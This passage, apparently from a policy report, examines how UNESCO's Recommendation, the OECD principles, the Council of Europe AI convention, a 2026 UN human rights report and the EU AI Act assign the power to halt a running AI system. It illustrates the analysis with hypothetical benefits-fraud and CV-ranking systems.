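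That proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after a week of talks, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any country can block one. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. ABC News notes that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

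Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because governments have moved from discussing the subject to drawing up rules, but, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains, those rules could be legally binding or optional. States also haven't agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon or meaningful human control, and they would have to decide whether control includes being able to call off an attack once it has begun. Even a binding treaty would apply only to the states that joined it.

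## What do UNESCO and other international instruments say about stopping an AI system?

Governments have found it easier to agree on general texts about civilian AI than on autonomous weapons. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its AI principles in 2024. That year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. All three texts leave each country to decide who may order a running system to stop. In June 2026 the UN human rights office instead set out what existing human rights law requires of states that use AI.

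### Final decisions and responsibility in UNESCO's text

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021, and the printed version followed in 2022. Its 141 paragraphs address member states first, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and offer guidance to everyone else who builds or uses it. They cover a system's whole life, from research to "end-of-use, disassembly and termination".

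Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" when a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or when it may involve life and death. In the hypothetical benefits office, a wrongly held housing payment could lead to an eviction, which is difficult to reverse, so a person should make the final decision on each held claim. The officer already does this, but the faulty fraud score keeps running anyway. It is also unclear who decides that an effect is irreversible. The paragraph applies where decisions "are understood" to have such an impact, so an office that thought of a hold as a short delay might conclude that it didn't apply.

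The same paragraph includes a firmer statement that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This rules out those uses entirely, even if people review the outputs.

Paragraph 36 accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions, a principle that the Geneva weapons talks have yet to turn into treaty law. The paragraph covers handing control over but not taking it back. Suppose the benefits office decided five years ago to let the software hold payments, and signed a contract under which only the supplier can switch it off. The office could claim to have respected paragraph 36 because humans made that decision, even though it has no practical way to reverse it. A critic could cite the words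 "limited contexts" in response, but they offer little support.

Health care gets a stricter rule. Under paragraph 123(e), humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that some person or existing legal entity is ethically and legally responsible for every stage of a system's life. Paragraph 68 opposes legal personality for AI systems, so that responsibility can't be shifted to the system itself. These provisions give an injured person somebody to sue after something has gone wrong, but they don't give the responsible party any power beforehand. If a ministry is responsible for the fraud score but only the supplier can turn it off, the arrangement satisfies paragraph 35 but breaks the rule, from the engineering version of meaningful human control, that a person's authority should match their responsibility.

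Paragraph 35 also extends oversight beyond individuals to include "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". This improves on the idea of a human in the loop, because an auditor or a claimants' organisation might see a pattern that a single reviewer would miss. However, it is unclear what public overseers could do about such a pattern.

Paragraph 38 comes closest to describing a person with real power. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights, and to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who is "able to review and correct the decision". This covers private companies as well as public offices, and it nearly describes the benefits officer's job. But correcting a decision is an override in the terms used here, and nothing in the paragraph lets the staff member suspend a system that keeps producing the same mistake. Under paragraph 127, users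 should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system that imitates a living being and ask for a human instead, but the system keeps running for everybody else.

### Enforcement and prohibition

Under paragraph 55, governments should investigate and redress the harms that AI systems cause, "by enacting strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions", and should build institutions that can do this. A law allowing a regulator to issue stop orders would be one such mechanism, but so would a law allowing only fines or compensation, so a government could say it had followed the paragraph without authorizing stop orders.

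Paragraph 57 is the nearest thing in the Recommendation to a halt. It sets out a sequence of questions that states and public authorities should ask about "existing and proposed AI systems":

- Is it appropriate to use AI for this purpose at all?
- If so, which method is appropriate?
- Would using it violate or abuse the state's obligations under human rights law?

If the answer to the last question is yes, they should "prohibit its use". The paragraph includes existing systems, so it applies to a fraud score already in use, which many impact assessment rules would not cover.

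The paragraph still omits most of what a stop order would need. The assessment is a self-assessment, so the office that chose the software and defended its budget may also be the one judging it. The trigger for stopping a system is a violation of human rights obligations, which is much harder to establish than the EU AI Act's test for deployers, "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk. Inaccuracy alone in a score might never meet that threshold. The paragraph doesn't provide for suspending the system during the assessment, set a deadline, or include a rule on restarting. And because it addresses "Member States and public authorities" together, a benefits office could wait for the ministry to act while the ministry waited for the data protection authority.

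Other paragraphs supply pieces of what is missing. Paragraph 43 calls for the protection of whistle-blowers, which would help an officer who reported the pattern about people who move. Under paragraph 56, states might set up certification schemes that require some systems to be certified again later, and a system that failed could lose its certificate. Paragraph 58 encourages organisations to consider appointing an independent AI Ethics Officer to oversee impact assessments, audits and monitoring, but with no stated power to act on the results. Under paragraph 62, a state that buys AI for sensitive areas, including welfare, should have suitable authorities, but again only to monitor the AI's effects.

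UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence includes a precautionary rule, although it appears in the chapter on the environment. Paragraph 86 calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards can justify its use. Without such evidence, the precautionary principle should prevail, and where the environmental damage is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

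The Recommendation covers evidence gathering at length and contains a clear sentence about prohibition, but no paragraph connects the two by requiring an office to receive the evidence and decide. It also doesn't name a person or body who may halt a running system. Arthur Sidney's test of institutional authority checks for this same gap between evidence and decision, which the benefits officer also encountered.

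### Whether a voluntary text can do more

One could fairly object that this expects too much of a recommendation. Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis", but in the preamble UNESCO asks them to take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" under their own constitutions. The text is meant to be a basis for national law. Countries divide power differently between ministries, regulators and courts, and an international text that gave data protection authorities the power to halt AI systems would be useless in a country without such an authority.

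This seems a good reason for the drafters not to name an office themselves, but they could still have asked each state to designate an authority with the power to suspend a system. Paragraph 38 already asks for a designated member of staff without specifying the department or grade, and a similar request for an authority would have been no harder to fit into different constitutions.

There is some evidence that UNESCO's texts turn into rules. Paraguay wrote a regulation on the use of AI in its courts with UNESCO's support, and the country's Supreme Court of Justice adopted it. According to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*, the regulation limits AI to a support tool and requires disclosure when AI influences judicial processes. The case shows that voluntary language can become binding when it is adopted by an institution that already has authority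 over the people it covers. It doesn't show that states adopt these texts unprompted, because UNESCO helped draft the regulation. The regulation was also modelled more closely on UNESCO's later guidelines for courts than on the 2021 Recommendation.

A legal power to stop an AI system is also of little use if the authority that holds it has no one able to exercise it. The Recommendation acknowledges that countries differ in how prepared they are, and in paragraph 49 UNESCO undertook to develop a method for assessing each country's readiness, including its laws, institutions and technical resources. Under paragraph 63, states should strengthen the capacity of judges. An authority without engineers or access to a system's logs would struggle to tell whether the system was dangerous or just badly explained, and might reasonably hesitate to switch it off.

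### UNESCO's guidelines for courts

In a 2023 UNESCO survey of judges and other judicial staff, 44% of respondents already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI (UNESCO, 2024). UNESCO reported these results while drafting its guidelines for courts. Use of these tools has surely grown since the survey.

These figures suggest that suspending an AI tool in a court may be hard. Suspension assumes that the institution adopted the tool and can withdraw it. If many judges and clerks started using a public chatbot on their own initiative, the court may have no contract to end and no central way to turn the tool off. It would have to forbid its staff to use the tool and then find out whether they had obeyed.

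UNESCO published the final *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in December 2025. They contain fifteen principles, including human oversight, transparency, security and auditability, according to *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* by the law firm OlarteMoure. Broadly, the guidelines say that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. Courts so far use AI mostly for supporting work, such as sorting and searching documents, translating, transcribing hearings and helping to draft texts, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* by the law firm Marval.

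Human oversight probably means more in a court than in most offices. A judge is independent, has legal training, and must usually give reasons, so the power to reject an output is rarely in doubt. American judges could reject COMPAS scores, but the program stayed in use. Auditability makes it possible to find patterns across thousands of cases that no single judge would notice. Withdrawing a system after an audit requires someone with the authority to act on the findings, perhaps a court president, a judicial council or a justice ministry. A ministry that could switch tools on and off during a case would have a new kind of influence over judges, so judicial independence is an argument for putting the power inside the judiciary.

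### The OECD's switch

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20 adopted principles based on them the same year. Like UNESCO's text, they are not binding. A revision in May 2024 added that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.

This wording is in several ways better than anything in UNESCO's Recommendation. It separates correcting a system from retiring it. It applies when a system *risks* causing harm, so nobody has to wait for an injury or prove a violation of human rights. The word "safely" accounts for the damage an abrupt halt can do. The wording also fits AI agents, which can go wrong mid-task without producing a single output for a reviewer to reject.

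The OECD principle's weakness is that it describes what must be possible but not who may do it. A software company could satisfy it by building an excellent off switch into the fraud score, documenting and testing it, and keeping it at headquarters. The benefits office would still have to ask the company to use the switch. In the terms used earlier, the OECD text calls for ability but leaves power, duty and protection to others. Even the ability is qualified, since "as appropriate" leaves room for a developer to decide that its product doesn't need such a mechanism.

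The two texts would work better together than either does alone. UNESCO's paragraph 57 gives a reason to prohibit a system and addresses those who could do so, but it lacks the mechanism that the OECD principle provides. A legislature could combine them fairly easily by requiring that mechanism and giving a named authority the right to trigger it.

### How human oversight dropped out of the European treaty

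The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a different kind of instrument. It is a treaty, and will bind the states that ratify it once it comes into force. Its drafters started with a right to human review and removed it piece by piece. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, reconstructs the sequence in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (2026):

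- In December 2021 a preparatory committee wanted a mandatory right to human review, at a minimum, wherever public bodies take decisions with or through AI.
- The first draft, in June 2022, gave people a right to human review of any decision that AI took or substantially informed and that could affect their rights or legal interests. They would also have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person.
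- By July 2023 the right to human review had disappeared, while the option of dealing with a person remained.
- By December 2023 that option had gone too. A phrase in brackets recognised the "importance of human review/oversight".
- The final text of 2024 dropped the phrase.

Article 15 now requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights, without listing any. Article 8 requires oversight, but this means institutional supervision through bodies and processes such as audits, review boards and regulators. The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review in March 2024. A month later, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for the deleted words to be restored.

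The drafting group met behind closed doors, so no public record explains the deletions. Amoroso relies on press reports that states outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, pressed for softer wording. The United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics thought the drafters had weakened the treaty to win signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

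All four did sign, but the treaty also has to be ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU's does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. The drafters had accepted weaker text to get broad membership, but at that point the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications before it could bind anyone.

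The deletions removed only limited protection. Amoroso defines human oversight as people reviewing, validating or overruling *individual* outputs. The 2022 draft would have given a benefits claimant a valuable right to have someone look again at their case, but it would not have let anyone take the score out of use. Two surviving provisions come closer to allowing that. Article 16 obliges each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 26 requires independent bodies with the necessary powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

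A duty to *assess the need* for a ban is weaker than a duty to ban, since a government can assess the need and find none. Article 26 also does not specify which powers an oversight body must have. Still, a regulator that could only send letters would have trouble meeting the article's description, which gives campaigners and national courts some basis for challenging weak oversight. The treaty leaves the details to national law because it is not a product-safety law with procedures for recalls and withdrawals.

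The treaty lets each party choose how to deal with private actors. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the main obligations to them through the AI Act, so the Act sets the detailed rules for companies in the EU, and it does include a stop function. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's own principles to private actors, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

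### Whether human rights law requires oversight anyway

The Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the treaty, still includes human oversight. When AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", before or after the decision. The system should respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. Overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Much of this wording is nearly identical to a recital of the EU AI Act, which the EU was negotiating at about the same time.

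Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that all the parties accept can form part of a treaty's context and so help to fix its meaning. Government experts wrote the Explanatory Report and nobody seems to have objected to it, which would normally count in its favour, but the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Amoroso therefore treats it as a supplementary aid, available when the treaty's words are ambiguous, as those of Article 15 plainly are. The report also says only that there "should" be human oversight, which makes oversight the preferred way to satisfy Article 15 but leaves a state free to choose another.

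Amoroso then tries to derive a binding duty from a different source, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The court has long held that states must not only refrain from violating rights themselves but also regulate dangerous activities to reduce foreseeable risks. Most of the cases concern industry and the environment. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), for example, the court found a violation of the right to life after methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed people living nearby. An expert report had warned of the danger two years before. AI systems that decide on benefits or bail also create foreseeable risks, so Amoroso argues that states must regulate those too. Because AI systems fail in strange ways, without understanding what their inputs and outputs mean, technical checks alone cannot replace a person's judgment. Human oversight would then be the only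 adequate measure, and therefore an obligation rather than a recommendation.

The first half of this argument is strong. It would be odd if a state had to regulate a rubbish tip but could ignore software that wrongly cut off thousands of families. The step from regulation to human oversight is more doubtful. The court usually leaves states some choice about how to reduce a risk, and a government might prefer stricter testing, a narrower use, or no AI at all. The claim that a person is irreplaceable also depends on facts that may change, including whether human reviewers catch errors that a second AI system would miss. Amoroso limits the claim to the present and concedes that time pressure, deference to superiors and the punishment of mistakes can turn review into rubber-stamping.

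The rubbish tip case supports stopping a system more strongly than it supports reviewing its outputs, because the authorities knew about a continuing danger and did not deal with it in time. If a state has a duty to contain a risk it knows about, and nobody can repair the system, some public body must be able to take the system out of service. This inference goes beyond Amoroso's article, and no court has yet drawn it for AI. But it relies on fewer assumptions about how well human reviewers perform than the argument for reviewing outputs does.

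### The UN human rights office's report

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reasoned in a similar way in a report of 18 June 2026. Its central idea is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm that it knows or ought to know about. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces the report's argument to two classic disputes. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State, and it limited how the smelter could operate. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and had failed to warn ships.

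Under this standard, a state can hardly excuse biased or mistaken decisions by its own AI system as unexpected, because researchers have documented such problems in automated decisions for years. The High Commissioner argues that the opacity and scale of AI increase the state's responsibility, because a small error rate can affect a whole population before anyone notices.

The report is firmest about risks that cannot be reduced, where states should refrain from deploying the system or prohibit its use altogether, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary from the civil-society project CADE. This may apply in areas including welfare administration, policing, migration, border control and the military. The report also recommends that supervisory authorities in higher-risk settings have powers to investigate and enforce, including the power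 to order independent audits. People should have a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and obtain human review, and public registries should show which systems the state is using. The registries also matter for halting systems, because people need to know a system is in use before they can ask for its suspension.

García Salamanca thinks that this precautionary approach effectively shifts the burden of proof, so that the state must show a system is safe to deploy and the people affected need not prove that it has hurt them. The benefits officer has to supply the proof at present, but under this approach the manager would have to explain why it was safe to keep holding the payments of people who had moved house. The reversal is clearest before deployment, but the High Commissioner wants due diligence to continue throughout a system's life. It would make little sense to require proof of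 safety at the start and then ignore later evidence that the system is unsafe.

A report to the Human Rights Council does not bind states, although many of the treaties it interprets do. García Salamanca's main reservation is about governments that lack the will or the technical ability to carry out the assessments. The report proposes no binding compliance mechanism for them, and it closes by recommending that states use the human rights office's advisory services.

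| Text | Addressed to | Binding? | Provision closest to a halt | Who may halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Member states, with guidance for everyone involved in AI | No | Prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations | "Member States and public authorities"; no particular office |
| OECD AI Principles, as revised in 2024 | Governments, and those who develop or operate AI | No | Mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a harmful system | Not specified |
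| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | States that ratify it, and the EU | Yes, once in force | Assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban | Each party decides under its own law |
| UN human rights office report, 2026 | States | No, though it interprets binding law | Do not deploy, or prohibit, uses whose risks the state cannot reduce | States, with enforcement powers for supervisory authorities in higher-risk settings |

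## What power does the EU AI Act give the person overseeing a system?

The EU AI Act requires companies to equip an overseer to reject an AI system's outputs and halt the system, but it doesn't oblige anyone to obey the overseer. The Act is binding law, unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, and companies that break it face fines. However, its human oversight duties do not apply yet.

Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most here. *Article 14* governs how providers design high-risk systems, *Article 26* governs how deployers use them, and *Article 20* sets out what providers must do when they have reason to think their system breaks the rules.

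Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and a recruiter who reviews the rankings is the overseer. After a few months, the recruiter notices that applicants with a gap of a year or more in their CV nearly always rank near the bottom, even if they have long experience in shops. Many of them took time off to look after children.

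### What the software company has to build

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Discrimination against parents could violate a fundamental right, so the recruiter has found the kind of problem that oversight is supposed to catch.

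The provider can build oversight measures into the software where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might add a screen that explains each ranking, or instruct the chain to have someone read a sample of low-ranked CVs every week. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

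- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

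To monitor the software properly, the recruiter needs to see results across many applicants, because the problem with career gaps would be hidden if the software showed one CV at a time. The recruiter might override the ranking by moving a single applicant up the list. The recruiter could also decline to use the ranking for an unusual vacancy, such as an in-store pharmacist, and read those CVs by hand. But the article limits this choice to a "particular situation", so it does not give the recruiter a right to abandon the software.

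The stop button would have to end any automatic rejections as well as the rankings. To leave the system in a safe state, the software would also have to keep the applications in a queue until staff could read them.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider some room to do less. The software company might argue that a CV ranker needs no stop button, because it runs once a night and staff can ignore the results. Similarly, Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but only "where appropriate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the Polish legal publication In Principle, infers that lawmakers did not intend to require these functions from every provider of a high-risk system.

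Article 14(1) still requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and it does not qualify that requirement by proportionality. Proportionality can therefore affect which tools a provider supplies, but it should not excuse a design that leaves the recruiter unable to do anything. It can also raise the standard, since a more dangerous or more autonomous system calls for stronger measures. The provider first decides what is proportionate, and probably nobody outside the company will check that decision until something goes wrong.

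### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The check may be fairly light in practice. According to Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks automatically.

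The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Under this wording, a national parliament can exempt a police force, but the force can't exempt itself. In these areas, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Where the rule applies, it comes closer than anything else in Article 14 to giving reviewers a legal power. The deployer cannot lawfully act on a match without two confirmations, so a reviewer who refuses to confirm limits what the deployer may do. But the refusal covers only that match, and the rule does not prevent the deployer from asking somebody else. The recruiter has no equivalent power, because CV ranking is not biometric identification.

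### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26(2), the supermarket chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A recruiter with 400 CVs to review in a morning would have a good argument that the chain had not provided that support. Companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. A chart may show who the recruiter's manager is, but not whether the recruiter can reject a ranking.

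No sentence in the Act directly requires deployers to keep their systems under human oversight. *In Principle* calls this an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26(2) could mean only that any overseers a deployer uses must be suitable. Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, might seem to support this reading. So might the explicit two-person rule for biometrics, which suggests that lawmakers could write a direct requirement when they wanted one.

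*In Principle* nevertheless concludes that deployers must provide oversight. Article 26(1) requires them to follow the provider's instructions, and those instructions must describe the oversight measures. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they carry out human oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were voluntary. This interpretation seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules on overseers by not appointing any. But it makes the deployer's duty depend heavily on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions would leave the deployer with a vague duty.

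The duty to suspend a system is clearer, and the benefits office would share it. Article 26(5) applies when the chain has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk. Article 79 defines that term by reference to the EU's general law on product surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose.

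If the recruiter's figures give the chain reason to suspect a serious problem, it must suspend use of the software, even without proof that the software discriminates. It must also inform the software company or its distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A single strange ranking would probably not be enough to trigger these duties. The article doesn't say how long the suspension must last or who may end it.

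As written, the duty to suspend might not apply if the chain used the software for something the instructions did not cover, such as choosing staff for promotion. But the chain would already be breaking its duty to follow the instructions. Banks can satisfy their monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

### When the provider has to act

If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps further copies from reaching the market, while a recall applies to copies that customers already have and can involve taking them out of service. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its customers.

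Suppose the chain reports the problem with career gaps, and the software company discovers that it never checked its training data for bias. It might correct the model in a week, or it might have to disable the ranking for every customer until it can. A correction by the software company also helps applicants at companies whose recruiters never noticed the problem.

The chain must respond to a risk whether or not anyone has broken a rule, but the software company's duty to correct or disable its product applies only if the software does not conform to the Act. The chain would therefore have to suspend its own use even if the company insisted that the software met every requirement. A market surveillance authority might then have to settle the disagreement.

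| Action | Who may or must take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one ranking | The recruiter | The software allows it and the chain has given the recruiter authority |
| Press the stop button | The recruiter | The provider has supplied one and the chain permits its use |
| Suspend the software across the chain | The chain must | It has reason to consider that proper use may present a risk |
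| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the software | The software company must | It has reason to consider that the software breaks the Act |
| Order the company to do so | The market surveillance authority | It finds that the software presents a risk and breaks the Act |
| Complain to that authority | Any applicant, or the recruiter | They have grounds to think someone has broken the Act |

### Does the overseer hold a legal power?

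Article 14 gives the recruiter only the ability to stop the software, which the provider must make possible before the recruiter sees it. The article does not require the recruiter's colleagues to stop using the rankings once the recruiter presses the stop button, or prevent a manager from switching the software back on.

The word "authority" in Article 26(2) is the best evidence that the Act goes further. A recruiter who needs a manager's approval for every override hardly has authority in the ordinary sense, so to comply, the chain must delegate some authority to its recruiters. If the instructions require the overseer to halt the ranking when it shows a certain pattern, a chain that forbids its recruiters to do so is probably also failing to follow the instructions.

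The recruiter may therefore end up with a real legal power, but it comes from the company, perhaps through a job description or an internal policy. The Act requires companies to give overseers authority but does not confer that authority itself. The company can also limit the power. It might let recruiters override single rankings but allow only the head of personnel to halt the system, and Article 26(3) makes that arrangement easy to defend. If the company later took the power away altogether, it would probably break the Act, but the recruiter would still have lost the power.

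Elsewhere, Article 26 does contain a binding rule about stopping. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect usually need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, the police must immediately stop that use of the system and delete the personal data linked to it. No police manager can overrule the refusal, whereas an overseer's decision to press "stop" has no comparable legal effect.

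An overseer can still influence a company through evidence. Once the recruiter has sent managers a report showing how applicants with career gaps fare, the chain will find it hard to deny that it had "reason to consider" a risk. It would then have to suspend the ranking even if the managers disagreed with the recruiter, and a manager who switched it back on would expose the chain to a fine. The report may therefore be more effective than the stop button, provided that an authority eventually reads it.

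### Reprisals, fines and complaints

The Act protects overseers who report an infringement but has no specific protection for those who halt a system. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive sets common minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. The Commission has opened an encrypted reporting channel that lets whistleblowers stay anonymous. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission says protection against retaliation covers reports of infringements of the Act only from 2 August 2026.

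The recruiter could rely on this protection if the chain dismissed them for reporting an infringement. A recruiter who pressed the button but reported nothing, and was dismissed for delaying 3,000 applications, would have to rely on ordinary employment law. A recruiter who did both would be in a better position, but the chain could claim that it objected to the delay and not to the report. This seems a serious omission, since the Act requires companies to enable people to stop a system but does not protect them from dismissal for doing so.

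Fines apply to the companies. *Chapter XII*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties of providers or deployers. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The chain could be fined for giving the recruiter no authority or for failing to suspend the software, and the software company for supplying a system that nobody could effectively oversee.

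If the software company had also developed the general-purpose model underneath its product, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it. That office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company take corrective action. A daily penalty suits a refusal to shut down a system better than a single fine, because the amount owed rises each day the system stays on.

Individuals have much weaker means of enforcement. Article 85, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints "into account", but the article does not require it to order a halt or even to decide each complaint. A rejected applicant or the recruiter could complain, but the Act gives neither an express right to ask a court to order the chain to appoint a proper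 overseer or suspend the software.

The Act's drafters assumed that other laws would fill this gap. *Recital 170* states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI systems harm. The applicant might sue for discrimination or use the data-protection rule on automated decisions. Articles 26(7) and 26(11) require employers to tell affected workers and applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. People affected by certain decisions can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (this right is reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*). These rights may give an applicant enough information to bring a case, but the case would be about the applicant's treatment, not the recruiter's authority.

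### What applies in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not yet bind the supermarket chain or the software company. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as the CV ranker. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the wording of the three articles.

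The European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The official reason was that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so the criticism is not a call for stronger oversight.

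The new regulation also clarifies an exemption that could matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Putting a single copy on the market before that date is enough to exempt the whole model. The software company could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without having to meet Article 14. The chain would not have to comply with Article 26 for that system either.

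Software changes often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The exemption gives the company a reason to leave a flawed design alone, since a thorough repair might bring the whole product under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline would apply to the benefits office's fraud score if the supplier had put it on the market before December 2027.

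The rules may also become narrower for systems built into products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 20. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

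Some parts of the Act already apply. Chains and software companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since July 2026 they have not had to guarantee any particular level of understanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, market surveillance authorities have had their powers over risky systems since 2 August 2026. However, they cannot yet find that a company has broken an oversight duty that is not in force. For the same reason, a recruiter who reported a missing stop button today would probably not be reporting an infringement of Article 14.

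### Standards and guidance

Companies preparing for December 2027 have little official detail to work from. A company that follows an EU harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but the relevant draft, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in development in December 2025. In July 2026 the EU cited the lateness of standards as a reason for postponing the Act. The new regulation also adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission is to write guidelines, but sets no deadline for that part.

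Spain's AI supervisory agency has written its own non-binding guideline (AESIA, 2025) as part of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies test the Act's requirements. The agency last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the postponement, and said it would update the guideline once the EU had adopted the Omnibus.

The guideline divides Article 14(4) into helping people understand a system and making them aware of their autonomy over it. It requires a person to be present at some point in the process, but not to intervene in every decision, since often they cannot or should not. Where people can oversee less, the company needs stricter checks and governance. In one of the guideline's two running examples, a failed sensor causes an insulin pump to propose the wrong dose, which the patient may inject if no doctor reviews it.

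AESIA places final responsibility for a system's actions on people at both the provider and the organisation using it. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of those people can order a halt.

### Blame and institutional distrust

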